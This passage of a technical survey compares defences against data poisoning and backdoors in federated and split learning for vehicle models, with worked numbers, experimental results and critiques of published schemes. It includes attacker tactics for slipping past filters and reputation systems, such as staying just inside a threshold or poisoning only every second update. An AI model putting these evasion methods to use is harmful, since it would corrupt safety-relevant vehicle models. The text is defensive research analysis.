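The default tests rarely include a round without attackers. When 30 of 100 vehicles are malicious and the server picks 20 for each round, only about one round in 3,300 has no attacker, at least until exclusion begins. If only one vehicle in 100 were malicious, 80% of rounds would have none. Once the last attacker has been excluded, every round is free of attackers, but the filter keeps discarding vehicles.

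Liu and Papadimitratos ran FedTrident without malicious vehicles, but they report only the attack success rate for that run, which stayed low. The low rate suggests that the model seldom misread water as dry, but it does not measure the share of honest updates the server discarded, or accuracy in conditions that few vehicles had seen. The check on the new model gives only partial protection because it covers the two suspected classes but not the other four.

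A server could discard fewer honest vehicles by first testing whether two groups describe the vehicles much better than one, and discarding none if they don't. Honest vehicles from two regions might still form two groups, so the test would not replace counting wrongly discarded vehicles.

### Intrusion detectors trained on real vehicle data

The output-neuron method applies only when attackers relabel a class in a multi-class task. Intrusion detectors often have only two classes, attack and benign, in which case there is no need to search for the attacked neurons. The remaining difficulty is telling poisoned updates from those of honest participants.

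In *Robust Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Autonomous Vehicles against Poisoning Attacks*, Lam, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained federated detectors on Car-Hacking and CAN-MIRGU, the two sets of real vehicle recordings from their 2025 MobiSec study. According to the abstract, the detectors remain accurate under poisoning as long as most clients are not compromised. The abstract attributes this robustness to the federated models themselves and mentions no filter.

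Plain averaging was robust under nearly the same condition in the MobiSec study, where malicious clients flipped labels in both directions. If the new poisoning scenarios also flip labels in both directions, the result provides little evidence about attackers who only relabel attacks as benign.

The server needs neither labelled data nor a simulator, and Lam and colleagues report that local training is fast enough for vehicles with little computing power. However, the approach does need labelled recordings of attacks on real vehicles. The researchers say many detectors for vehicles learn from ordinary Internet traffic instead, which they consider impractical.

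### Driving policies learned in simulation

Some vehicle models, such as driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, have no labels for an attacker to flip. The policy learns by trial and error, receiving a reward for each safe action and a large penalty for a collision. Each participant, or agent, sends the server a gradient that describes how the policy should change. The network in the tests below has a single output, the car's acceleration, so the server can't look for classes under attack.

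Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, designed a filter called SecApp for this setting. In every round, the server proceeds in three steps:

1. It keeps a gradient only if more than half of all gradients lie within a distance $\psi$ of it.
2. It averages the gradients it has kept and selects the one nearest to that average as the centre, $g_c$.
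3. It returns to the full set of gradients and accepts each $g_k$ that satisfies

$$\|g_k - \bar g\| \le \lambda\,\|g_c - \bar g\|$$

where $\bar g$ is the combined gradient from the previous round. The average of the accepted gradients is the new combined gradient.

The example with the snowy vehicles shows what $\lambda$ does. Seven vehicles send 0.10, the two snowy vehicles send 1.0 and the attacker sends 5.0. The previous combined value was 0. With $\psi = 0.5$, the server keeps the seven updates of 0.10, so the centre is 0.10. With $\lambda = 10$, the server accepts everything up to 1.0, which includes the snowy vehicles but not the attacker, and gets the honest mean of 0.30. With $\lambda = 5$ it also rejects the snowy vehicles, and with $\lambda = 50$ it accepts the attacker.

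These numbers suit the rule, but an attacker who knows the rule can send a value just inside the limit. With $\lambda = 10$, the limit is ten times as far from $\bar g$ as the centre is. Two attackers among ten, both at the limit and in the same direction, would move the average by twice the distance from $\bar g$ to the centre, which is more than the eight honest agents contribute if they stay close to the centre.

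Zhang and colleagues ran tests with ten agents, two of them malicious, and 2,000 training rounds. The policy controlled cars driving between a leading and a following vehicle, and they counted how often it avoided a collision in more than 50,000 simulated scenarios. They excluded scenarios that violated the laws of nature.

Without an attack, every method had a no-collision rate of 100%. Under eight poisoning attacks, plain averaging fell to between 8% and 15%. Krum reached 100% under three of the attacks, while the median, trimmed mean and FoolsGold each did so under four, and FLAME under five. SecApp reached 100% under all eight, including one in which the attacker knew SecApp's rules and every agent's gradient. It maintained that rate when 40% of agents were malicious but failed once most agents were malicious.

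Every result in this comparison is either 100% or below 15%, so a policy seems either to brake properly or to fail in most scenarios. The perfect scores therefore show that the attacks did not make the policy fail, but they can't show whether an attack weakened it slightly.

Unlike the road-condition studies, the SecApp study reports how often the filter rejected honest agents. SecApp rejected 2.5% of them when there was no attack and between 0.4% and 3.8% under attack. It accepted at most 2% of malicious agents.

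Those rates depend on well-chosen thresholds. Zhang and colleagues used $\psi = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$. With $\psi = 0.1$, the server discarded so many honest gradients that the no-collision rate was 82% without an attacker and between 24% and 46% under attack. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rate was between 11% and 23% under attack. Loose thresholds also failed, though under fewer attacks. An attack that keeps malicious gradients within the spread of honest ones reduced the rate to 29% with $\psi = 10$ and to 18% with $\lambda = 1000$.

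SecApp needs a simulator, a much larger requirement than a set of labelled images. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from drone recordings of a stretch of the I-695 highway in Baltimore. The agents train in the simulator, and after filtering, the server runs its own trials to make each update less erratic. Without these trials, the general rules reached no-collision rates of only 81% to 85%, even when every agent was honest.

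The simulator also needs protection, because the server's trials enter the model after the filter and an attacker who tampered with them would bypass it. The driving scenarios cover only braking and keeping a distance in a line of cars. Protecting a policy for junctions or lane changes would require simulating those situations and choosing the thresholds again.

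## Detecting malicious vehicles in split learning

The median, Krum, FedTrident and SecApp all compare updates that vehicles computed from the same starting model. In plain split learning, each vehicle starts from the model the previous vehicle left, so no two updates share a starting point and defences must compare something else. The published defences for split learning did well in their designers' tests. Only one of them was tested on transport images, and when a rival team reran it, it let through far more attacks than its designers had reported.

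### Why federated filters do not carry over

Suppose a parameter value of 1.0 best fits the honest vehicles' data and −1.0 best fits an attacker's. Training on a vehicle's data moves the parameter halfway from its current value to the one that best fits that data. In federated learning, all vehicles start from the same value, say 0, so each honest vehicle returns a change of +0.5 and the attacker returns −0.5. The table shows five vehicles that train in turn instead.

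| Vehicle | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 3, malicious | 0.75 | −0.13 | −0.88 |
| 4, honest | −0.13 | 0.44 | +0.56 |
| 5, honest | 0.44 | 0.72 | +0.28 |

The four honest vehicles have identical data, but their changes range from +0.25 to +0.56. The largest comes from vehicle 4, which is undoing the attack. The minus sign identifies the attacker here, but in a real fleet, honest vehicles with different data also change parameters in opposite directions. A server that instead discarded unusually large changes might discard vehicle 4's correction.

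*SafeSplit*, a defence that Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, adds that the direction of a change also depends on the starting model. Two vehicles with the same data can produce different updates if they start from different models.

Timing causes a second problem. A federated server can wait for all the updates and then leave out the bad ones. In split learning, if 12 vehicles train in turn and the third is malicious, the next nine build on the poisoned model, and a server that detects the attack only at the end of the round has to discard their work too. It could repeat the round without the malicious vehicle, but another one that behaved well the first time could attack during the repeat. If the server's filter always rejects at least one vehicle, the server would repeat rounds forever.

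The server also has less to inspect in split learning. FedTrident analyzes the output neurons of each vehicle's model, but in the U-shaped form those neurons stay on the vehicle. The server holds them in the two-part form, but it can still inspect only changes made from different starting points.

SplitFed is an exception. All vehicles begin each round with the same averaged outer part, so federated filters can at least be applied to that part.

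### Comparing groups that start together

*Pigeon-SL* restores a common starting point by running several chains of vehicles side by side. Park, Quek and Seo, who published it in August 2025, assume that at most $N$ of the $M$ vehicles are malicious and divide the fleet into $N+1$ groups. Even if every attacker lands in a different group, one group has none. A round has five steps:

1. The server shuffles the vehicles into $N+1$ equal groups and gives each group the same starting model.
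2. Within each group, the vehicles train in turn, as in plain split learning.
3. The last vehicle in each group runs a shared set of validation images through its layers and sends the activations to the server. Every vehicle received these images before training began.
4. The server completes the predictions, computes each group's average loss and keeps only the group with the lowest.
5. The last vehicle of the winning group passes its outer part to the first vehicle of every new group.

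Twelve vehicles, three of them malicious, form four groups of three. The attackers are in three different groups in 49% of rounds, which leaves one clean group. In another 49% they occupy two groups, and in the remaining 2% they all share one.

If the server selects a clean group, it keeps the work of three honest vehicles and discards that of the other six, two thirds of the honest work, however the attackers are spread. With no attackers, it discards nine of 12 honest turns.

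The loss grows with the number of attackers the operator wants to tolerate. The fleet in the road-condition experiments has 30 malicious vehicles among 100, so the scheme would need 31 groups of about three vehicles each. Each round would then keep the turns of about three of the 70 honest vehicles.

A variant called Pigeon-SL+ makes up for the lost training by having the winning group train three more times, so the new model again reflects 12 turns. The extra turns reuse the same three vehicles' data, so the training on the other six honest vehicles' data is still lost. They also use more bandwidth. With the settings in the digit experiment (5,000 training images per client and 3,000 shared ones), the clients upload activations for 60,000 images per round in plain split learning, 84,000 in Pigeon-SL and 129,000 in Pigeon-SL+.

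#### The handover

If the last vehicle in a group is malicious, it could send honest activations for the validation images, win the round and then hand over a corrupted outer part. To prevent this, the first vehicle in each new group runs the shared images through the part it received, and the server compares the results with the activations from the evaluation. At least one of the $N+1$ first vehicles is honest, so a corrupted part will produce a mismatch. The server then discards the winning group and picks another from the previous round.

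The check can also be turned against an honest group. A malicious first vehicle could receive a sound outer part but report false activations, and the server could not tell which of the two vehicles had lied. A signed cryptographic hash of the outer part, sent to the server before the handover, would settle the dispute. *ZORRO* uses such hashes to check that each client passes on the model it trained.

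#### Does the lowest loss identify the clean group?

Park, Quek and Seo accept that a group with an attacker may sometimes win. They argue that its lower loss then means the honest members outweighed the attacker, so the model is good whatever the attacker intended. This is reasonable for attacks that make the model worse on the validation images.

It fails for a backdoor, which leaves ordinary images alone. If the validation set contains no triggers, a group that has learned the backdoor can have the same loss as a clean one. The choice between them would then be a lottery, and the chance that a random group of three has no attacker is

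$$\frac{9}{12}\cdot\frac{8}{11}\cdot\frac{7}{10} \approx 0.38$$

A poisoned group would win about 62% of rounds. A careful attacker could win more often, since it has the validation images and can train on them to lower its group's loss. Pigeon-SL+ would then increase the damage by giving the winning attacker four turns in the round instead of one.

Keeping the validation images secret is difficult because the server needs a vehicle to run them through the outer layers, unless the server also holds those layers.

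Relabelling water as dry raises the loss on water images, but averaging over six road classes makes the increase smaller. The server could use the same activations to compute the loss for each class with little extra computation, and reject a group that did much worse than the others on one class.

Differences between clients' data would also distort the choice of group. *Pigeon-SL* assumes that every client's data and the shared validation images come from the same distribution. On real roads, a group with several cars from a snowy region might lose to one whose data better resemble those images.

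#### Results

The digit experiment used the arrangement above, with 12 clients, three of them malicious. Pigeon-SL trained steadily under flipped labels, altered activations and altered gradients, while plain split learning fluctuated. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with four malicious clients among 20, both versions of Pigeon-SL learned even under altered activations, where plain split learning failed. Accuracy and speed fell as the number of attackers grew.

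Park, Quek and Seo show these results as training curves, without a table of final accuracies, so it is hard to say how large the gains were. They did not test a backdoor or uneven data. Their SplitFed baseline also used the grouping and the validation test, so its steady training on the digits can't be credited to SplitFed alone.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

SafeSplit keeps the vehicles in a single training chain and checks the model for poisoning after each turn, before the next vehicle receives it. It was designed to defend against backdoors in U-shaped split learning, where the server holds only the middle layers. The server stores a copy of those layers after each turn and keeps as many copies as there are vehicles. SafeSplit assumes that fewer than half of the vehicles are malicious.

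The first of its two tests looks at how broadly a vehicle changed the server's layers. The server treats the change as a grid of numbers and rewrites it as a sum of waves, using the discrete cosine transform (also used to compress photographs). Slow waves describe broad shifts across the grid, and fast waves describe fine detail. Early in training, a network mostly changes in the slow waves. Rieger and colleagues reason that a backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, so planting one requires another broad shift. For checkpoint $B_t$, the server computes

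$$S_t = \text{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t - B_{t-1})$$

and adds up the distances from $S_t$ to its nearest neighbours among the stored changes. A high total means that the vehicle changed the model differently from most others.

The second test measures rotation. Taken together, the parameters form one long vector, and the angle between two checkpoints is

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{B_t \cdot B_{t-1}}{\|B_t\|\,\|B_{t-1}\|}\right)$$

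The server calculates how quickly this angle changes over time and gives each checkpoint a score. Rieger and colleagues describe the measure as robust to scaling, because stretching the whole vector leaves the angle unchanged. However, a larger step perpendicular to the vector still turns it further, so an honest vehicle that trained for longer could get a higher score.

With ten vehicles, each test passes the six checkpoints with the lowest scores. The server searches back from the newest checkpoint until it finds one that passed both tests. If vehicle 10 is malicious and fails, and vehicle 9 is honest but fails one test, the server returns to vehicle 8's checkpoint. The next vehicle continues from there, using vehicle 8's outer parts. The server discards the work of vehicles 9 and 10. Neither vehicle is banned, so an honest vehicle that failed by mistake gets another turn in the next round.

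The server always has a checkpoint to return to, because each of the two tests passes six of the ten checkpoints, so at least two pass both. But each test also fails the other four, even when all the vehicles are honest. If the newest checkpoint ranked no better than any other, the server would reject honest work at least 40% of the time. Rieger and colleagues say that SafeSplit excludes honest checkpoints only occasionally. The drop in accuracy gives an indirect idea of how much honest work is lost. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, the model reached 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it.

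As printed, the formula for $S_t$ subtracts the previous stored checkpoint even if the server has just rejected it. An honest vehicle that trains right after an attacker would then seem to have made a huge change, because the difference would include the removal of the poison. An implementation can avoid this by subtracting the checkpoint the vehicle started from.

#### Results on traffic signs and other images

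The tests used ten clients, two of them malicious. For most data sets, the trigger was a small coloured rectangle. On CIFAR-10, the attackers also taught the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, a trigger that needs no image editing. Each cell gives the percentage without a defence, then with SafeSplit.

| Data | Backdoor accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 30.0 → 0.6 | 58.0 → 63.7 |
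| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3 → 0.0 | 66.6 → 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0 → 0.3 | 66.6 → 66.4 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 93.3 → 0.1 | 76.8 → 76.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 86.2 → 0.0 | 98.7 → 98.8 |
| Clothing | 79.8 → 3.4 | 83.0 → 84.6 |

The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to vehicles but also one of the easier ones. Without a defense, the backdoor worked only 30% of the time, the lowest rate in the table. The data were evenly distributed because, with so few clients, the model would otherwise have learned the 43 kinds of sign too poorly. Even so, the model misread more than a third of ordinary signs.

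On CIFAR-10, SafeSplit kept backdoor accuracy at zero when the data were less evenly distributed and when up to 40% of clients were malicious. It also resisted attackers who knew how it worked.

In a further experiment, similar to label flipping, the attackers tried to make the model swap two classes. Without a defence, they succeeded on only 22.7% of the images in those classes. SafeSplit lowered this to 3.8%, close to the 3.4% for an unattacked model. Rieger and colleagues attribute the attack's limited success without a defence to honest clients, whose correctly labelled images of the same classes undid part of the damage. Those clients have hardly any images with a backdoor trigger, so they can't undo a backdoor in the same way.

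Rieger and colleagues also adapted three federated learning defences to split learning. Krum compared the clients' changes to the server's layers. FreqFed, which clusters models by the low-frequency components of their weights, used the same rollback procedure as SafeSplit. Differential privacy limited the size of each change and added noise. None of the three stopped the backdoor, and differential privacy also lowered accuracy on the main task.

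The time each check takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles. Since the server runs a check after every turn, the total time for a round grows with the square of that number. This is not a problem for ten vehicles but could be for several hundred.

### Checking the outer layers

SafeSplit's server never examines the layers on the vehicles. *ZORRO*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, has each vehicle check those layers itself and prove that it did so.

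A vehicle receives the three most trusted recent versions of the outer layers, trains a fourth, and scores all four by the size of their low-frequency changes. It then multiplies the newest version's score by 0.7 and divides the oldest version's by 0.7, so that training moves forward when nobody is attacking. The vehicle drops the version with the highest score and marks the one with the lowest score as the version to continue from.

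Suppose the three older versions score 10, 11 and 12, from oldest to newest, and an honest vehicle adds one that scores 13. The adjustment raises the oldest version's score to 14.3, lowers the new version's score to 9.1, and leaves the other two unchanged. The vehicle drops the oldest version, which now has the highest score, and the next vehicle continues from the new one. If an attacker adds a version that scores 30 instead, its adjusted score is 21, the highest of the four, so the attacker has to drop its own version.

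An attacker would want to skip this step, so each vehicle must give both the server and the next vehicle a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. A vehicle therefore cannot hide that it skipped the step, and a false proof identifies the culprit. According to *ZORRO*, the defence reduces attack success to below 6% and adds less than ten seconds for a model with a million parameters on the client.

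The check requires one sound starting model but not an honest majority. However, the proof covers only the calculation, not the data. An honest vehicle driving in snow for the first time may make a large change to the model and have to discard it. An attacker can also pass with a valid proof by keeping its changes small.

### Filtering the activations

A server can also look for signs of data poisoning in the activations that vehicles send. In the two-part form, it receives the labels too, so it can check whether examples with the same label resemble one another. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Split Learning Using Intraclass-Distance Inflated Loss* (2023), Kohankhaki, Ayad and colleagues proposed a detection method based on intraclass distance, the distance between examples with the same label.

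Suppose three dry roads have activations of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The average distance between them is 0.13. If an attacker adds a flooded road with an activation of 5.0 and labels it "dry", the average distance rises to 2.07. This jump appears only once the model has learned to tell water from dry road. An honest vehicle with unusual dry roads would also cause a jump, but a smaller one. In the U-shaped form, the server has no labels, and a flooded road produces the same activations whether its label is true or false.

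*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) filters activations without using labels. The researchers designed it for a different kind of split learning, in which each client holds some of the features of the same examples and all clients train in parallel. On the road, this might be a junction where a camera, a radar and a sensor in the road all record the same passing car.

For each example, the server combines the clients' activations into one vector. It compresses the vectors to two dimensions, which removes noise, and then expands them again in a way that exaggerates the remaining differences. Next, it finds the median point and the radius $R$ of a ball around it that holds half of the examples. Keeping only that half would waste many good examples, so the server enlarges the radius to

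$$R' = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right)R$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the vectors and $\alpha$ is set to 1.5. When the variance is close to zero, the radius grows by two thirds. When it is 8.5, a possible sign of poisoning, the radius grows by only a tenth. The server discards everything outside the ball.

In tests with four clients, one of them malicious, the defence cut attack success from 43–94% to 2–9% across five attacks and four image sets. The two transformations accounted for much of this reduction, since filtering the original vectors without them left attack success on CIFAR-10 at 45–70%.

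#### Two teams, two results for SafeSplit

Dou and colleagues also adapted their method to U-shaped split learning and compared it with SafeSplit, using ten clients, two of them malicious, and SafeSplit's own backdoor attack. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, along with those reported by SafeSplit's designers for the data sets that both studies used.

| Data | SafeSplit, according to its designers | SafeSplit, rerun by Dou and colleagues | SecureSplit | No defence in the rerun |
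|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 or 0.3, depending on the trigger | 32 | 4 | 94 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0 | 23 | 5 | 92 |
| CINIC-10 photographs | – | 27 | 8 | 87 |
| ImageNette photographs | – | 15 | 6 | 72 |

The gap is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. The networks or the details of the attack may have differed, or SafeSplit may need careful tuning. Each team was also evaluating its own defence and found that it worked best. Until an independent team repeats the test, operators should not count on SafeSplit's near-zero figures.

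SecureSplit's results in the U-shaped form also call for caution because the method assumes that most examples are clean. When vehicles train in turn, every example in a batch comes from a single vehicle, and SafeSplit's standard attackers poison 75% of their data. A majority rule applied to a batch from such an attacker would keep the poisoned images and discard the clean ones. To avoid this, the server would have to include activations from earlier turns in the comparison, which come from slightly different versions of the outer layers.

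### Defences for SplitFed

In SplitFed, the server receives activations from all vehicles in the same round, so it can compare them directly. Xie and Lyu published the HealSplit defence for this setting in November 2025. The server links each activation to its nearest neighbours and passes scores along the links, much as Google's PageRank does with web pages. Poisoned activations tend to form tight clusters with few links to the rest, and the server flags activations with low scores.

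HealSplit replaces flagged activations instead of just deleting them. A generator trained on the clean activations produces substitutes, and a separate model accepts a substitute only if it clearly matches its label.

Xie and Lyu tested HealSplit in a digit experiment with ten clients. Less than a year later, Xie and colleagues tested it again in a digit experiment with 100 clients, alongside their newer defence, TOFD. The table shows percentage accuracy with evenly distributed data.

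| What the attackers altered | HealSplit, 10 clients | HealSplit, 100 clients | TOFD, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 96.9 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| Parameters of the client's part | 96.0 | 91.9 | 94.0 |
| Activations | 96.8 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Labels | 96.7 | 67.2 | 92.7 |
| Images and activations | 93.9 | 80.3 | 85.8 |
| Parameters and activations | 92.4 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
| Labels and activations | 93.9 | 49.5 | 83.7 |

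HealSplit did far worse in the retest when the attackers falsified labels. A likely reason is that it builds its links from the activations alone, and changing a label doesn't change the activation. That doesn't explain why it did so well with ten clients. The two experiments share an author, so rivalry between researchers is a less likely explanation for the poor result here than for SafeSplit.

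In the retest, simple federated rules beat HealSplit on false labels, with Krum reaching 89.8% and the median 83.0%. This is consistent with SplitFed clients starting each round together. HealSplit did better against altered activations, where Krum reached 77.9% and the median 75.1%.

In TOFD, the server uses the labels to compare each vehicle's activations with those it has previously accepted for the same class, so a flooded road labelled "dry" stands out. This also helps honest vehicles with an unusual mix of roads. If a car has seen mostly ice, the server checks whether its activations for ice resemble those from other vehicles, regardless of how much ice it has seen.

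A vehicle that looks suspicious gets a second chance. Let $C$ be the set of accepted vehicles and $d$ the distance between the distributions of their activations. The server readmits vehicle $i$ if

$$d(C,\; C \cup \{i\}) \;\le\; \max_{j \in C}\, d(C,\; C \setminus \{j\})$$

A vehicle is accepted only if adding it shifts the group's average by no more than removing a current member could. Suppose three accepted vehicles have average activations of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for ice. Removing one of them shifts the group's average by at most 0.1. A vehicle at 1.5 would shift it by 0.075 and is accepted, while one at 3.0 would shift it by 0.45 and is rejected.

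Even then, the server discards only the suspicious examples in the affected class and keeps the vehicle's other data. When Xie and colleagues had the server discard everything from a suspected vehicle, accuracy on uneven data fell from 81.8% to 71.5%. This is a good reason to filter examples before excluding vehicles when a few cars supply most of a fleet's snow images.

### When a vehicle drives out of range

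Only SafeSplit's experiments included transport data, in the form of traffic signs. The others used digits, clothing, everyday photographs or pictures of skin lesions, and none of their clients left partway through a training turn.

Real vehicles would do so often. If a roadside unit covers 600 metres of road, a car at 50 km/h crosses the area in 43 seconds. With an early cut, one pass in the road-surface example moves 4.7 GB, which would require 870 megabits per second for the whole crossing. An operator would have to give each car fewer images per turn or choose a later cut, and some turns would still break off.

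In plain split learning, a car that leaves early takes the current vehicle-side layers with it. The roadside unit still has the server layers, but they were adjusted to work with vehicle-side layers it doesn't have. To continue training, it needs an earlier copy of both sets of layers.

SafeSplit already stores the server's half of the model. Each vehicle also signs its outer parts and passes them on with those of earlier vehicles, so the next one can resume from an older checkpoint even if the vehicle that produced it has left. This still fails if the only vehicle holding the collection leaves. Rieger and colleagues mention that vehicles could send their outer parts to the server instead, but the server would then have the whole model. Storing encrypted copies on the server, as Gupta and Raskar suggested for ordinary split learning, would avoid this.

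Vehicles leaving can also undermine the honest majority that SafeSplit relies on. The server compares checkpoints from the most recent turns, and a parked malicious car can take many turns while honest cars pass through. Four attackers among ten vehicles could end up with six of the ten stored checkpoints. Keeping only one checkpoint per vehicle would prevent that, as long as a car can't return under a new identity.

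In Pigeon-SL, a vehicle's departure can remove the guarantee of a clean group. With 12 vehicles and three attackers, about half of the rounds have only one clean group. If one random vehicle leaves and the server drops its whole group, no clean group remains in about 12% of rounds. Skipping only the missing vehicle and letting the other two finish is safer, but it again requires a stored copy of the outer part. The last vehicle in the winning group is the hardest to replace because it has to hand its part to the first vehicle of every new group. If it leaves before doing so, the server has to fall back on the runner-up group, which may be poisoned.

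*ZORRO* requires the vehicle to stay connected to both the server and the next vehicle until the proof is complete. A dropped connection could look like a refusal to provide the proof, so the operator would need a rule that cancels the turn without treating the vehicle as an attacker.

SecureSplit is the only one of these defences whose designers varied how many clients took part in each round. With four clients, it remained effective when only one or two participated. This is an easier condition to handle than losing a client partway through a round, and in SecureSplit's original setting a missing client leaves a gap in every example. In the U-shaped version, each vehicle supplies complete examples, so the server can filter whatever arrived before the connection dropped.

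SplitFed copes best with departures, because the other vehicles don't have to wait and the server can average the parts it receives. The defences still depend on which vehicles stay. If 20 of 100 vehicles are malicious and 50 honest ones drive off, the attackers' share doubles to 40%. Xie and colleagues tested TOFD with up to 25% malicious vehicles, and its accuracy under altered images and activations fell from 91.0% with 5% to 79.1% with 25%. A malicious vehicle could also send poisoned activations and disconnect before handing in its outer part, leaving the server no outer part to check. The server should therefore hold back the changes from each vehicle's activations until the matching outer part arrives.

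## Excluding malicious vehicles and repairing the model

Discarding a poisoned update does not stop the vehicle that sent it from sending another. In the road-condition experiments, 30 of the 100 vehicles are malicious and 20 of the 100 are picked each round, so the attackers submit about 360 poisoned updates over 60 rounds. A filter that misses one in ten would let about 36 of them into the model.

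Banning a vehicle after one detection would stop this quickly, but filters also flag honest vehicles. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 4% of honest updates, close to the worst rate for SecApp. An average vehicle takes part in 12 of the 60 rounds, so its chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.96^{12}$, or 39%. The server would ban about 27 of the 70 honest vehicles, and those with unusual data, such as the few that drive in snow, would be the most likely to be banned.

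### Rating vehicles over several rounds

In FedTrident (Liu and Papadimitratos), the server keeps a rating between 0 and 1 for every vehicle. The rating starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 each time the filter accepts the vehicle's update. When the filter flags an update, the rating falls by 0.15 times the number of consecutive detections. If the rating reaches 0, the server bans the vehicle for the rest of the training run. The table shows how the rating changes for a new vehicle and for one that already has the full rating of 1.

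| Detections in a row | Points lost | New vehicle | Vehicle with a full rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0, banned | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | – | 0, banned |

The server picks each vehicle in one round out of five, so three detections take about 15 rounds on average, a quarter of the run. If malware takes over a car in round 40, the car may already have a full rating. The server would then need four detections to ban it, which take about 20 rounds, so training might end first.

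The rule is unlikely to ban an honest vehicle over occasional mistakes by the filter. If the filter flags the vehicle at random in 4% of its rounds, the chance of a ban within 12 appearances is well under one in 1,000. But a vehicle that the filter flags in more than about 21% of its rounds loses points on average, and at 50% the chance of a ban within 12 appearances is 69%. Such frequent false alarms are a realistic worry because FedTrident always discards one of two groups, even in a round without attackers. False alarms are also unlikely to be random, since a car from a snowy valley has much the same unusual data every time the server picks it.

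An attacker can exploit the forgiveness by poisoning only every second update. If the filter catches half of the poisoned updates, then in a typical cycle of four, the one detection lowers the vehicle's rating by 0.15 and the other three updates each raise it by 0.05. The rating therefore does not change overall, and the server never bans the vehicle. The attackers in FedTrident's tests flip labels in every round they join, so the results do not cover this behaviour.

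Even so, exclusion raised FedTrident's average source recall by more than twice as much as repairing the model, which added 4.8 percentage points.

### Fed-DTB's seven trust factors

A rating can also draw on evidence other than the updates. Alruwaili, Islam and Gondal (2025), in *Fed-DTB*, combine seven factors: alerts from an intrusion detector, the network connection, the vehicle's mechanical health, its energy use, its compliance with traffic rules, its part in training and feedback from users. The trust score is

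$$\tau = \tau_{\text{alert}} \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\,\tau_k$$

where $\tau_{\text{alert}}$ is 0 if the detector has raised a serious alert and 1 otherwise, and the weights $w_k$ of the other six factors add up to 1. A serious alert therefore cancels everything else.

In their abstract, Alruwaili and colleagues report 99.86% accuracy for "adversary detection". In the experiments, this figure is the intrusion detector's validation accuracy on a mix of normal and poisoned handwritten digits. They trained the detector in advance on both kinds, and made the poisoned digits by adding heavy random noise to the images and scrambling the labels. A detector that has learned to recognize noisy images may not catch a car that relabels clean photographs of water as dry.

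The figure also does not measure how well the full system sorts honest vehicles from malicious ones. In the run with 100 vehicles, 20 were malicious, but the system had excluded 56 by round 10, so at least 36 of the 80 honest vehicles were excluded. With 50 vehicles, it excluded 31, although only ten were malicious. Alruwaili and colleagues count some of the excluded vehicles as low performers, but the digits were unevenly divided, and a vehicle with an unusual mix of digits may look like a poor performer.

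The exclusion rule is deliberately strict. A vehicle can take part only if it scores at least one standard deviation above the historical mean. If scores were normally distributed, only about one in six vehicles would qualify.

Several of the factors have little to do with poisoning, since a car with a full battery, good brakes and a strong signal can still send false labels. The participation factor rises with the size of a vehicle's update and the amount of data it reports, so an attacker can raise its score by exaggerating both. Most seriously, each vehicle calculates its own trust score and sends it to the server along with its model. A self-reported score could help against a faulty sensor or a weak connection, but an attacker who controls the vehicle's software can suppress the alerts and report a perfect score.

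The system periodically gives more weight to the factors that correlate most with the overall trust score. Because that score is calculated from the weighted factors, a factor that starts with a large weight tends to keep it, whether or not it helps identify attackers.

Final accuracy was between 86% and 88%. Much of the rise during training would probably have happened anyway, because any model improves in its first rounds. Alruwaili and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic vehicle data and only one pattern of poisoning.

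### Ratings under changing pseudonyms

A rating works only if the server can tell that two updates came from the same vehicle. Pseudonym certificates are designed to make this difficult. If a vehicle could use a new pseudonym in every round, the server would treat each update as coming from a new vehicle rated 0.80, and no rating would fall to 0.

Liu and Papadimitratos compromise by letting the server link a vehicle's updates within one training run but not across runs, without revealing the vehicle's long-term identity. Their certificates last minutes to hours, so a run that outlasts a certificate would need a way to carry the vehicle's rating over to the next one, such as a number that the certificate authority issues for that run only.

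Linking a vehicle's updates across rounds reduces its privacy. The server can see which rounds the vehicle joined and can study its updates as a series, which may reveal more about its images than a single update would. Where vehicles connect through roadside units, the series may also reveal part of a vehicle's journey.

Because runs are unlinkable, a vehicle that the server has banned from one run could join the next with a clean rating. Keeping it out requires an authority that can connect the pseudonym to the registered vehicle. 李, 李 and colleagues (2026), in *面向高动态车载网的可验证联邦学习方案*, a paper on verifiable federated learning in fast-changing vehicle networks, describe how this could work. A management centre there divides its territory into areas and issues each vehicle a partial key for the area it is in. The centre removes a malicious vehicle as follows:

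1. It finds an update that points in a very different direction from the global one and sends the vehicle's pseudonym to the roadside unit.
2. The roadside unit uses its private key to compute part of the information needed to unmask the vehicle and returns it.
3. The centre combines this with its own secret and recovers the vehicle's real identity.
4. A trusted data centre records the identity and looks up the vehicle's public key, which the management centre uses to find the partial key and put it on a revocation list.
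5. When the vehicle enters another area, the centre finds the old partial key on the list and refuses to issue a new one.

Splitting the calculation in steps 2 and 3 protects honest drivers, since neither the roadside unit nor the management centre can unmask a vehicle alone. However, the scheme does not rate vehicles, so an honest vehicle could lose both its anonymity and its access after one unusual update. A safer design would rate vehicles and unmask one only after its rating reached 0.

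Refusing a key at the border does nothing about a vehicle that stays in the area. To shut it out, the roadside unit changes the key that the group shares. It broadcasts two polynomials,

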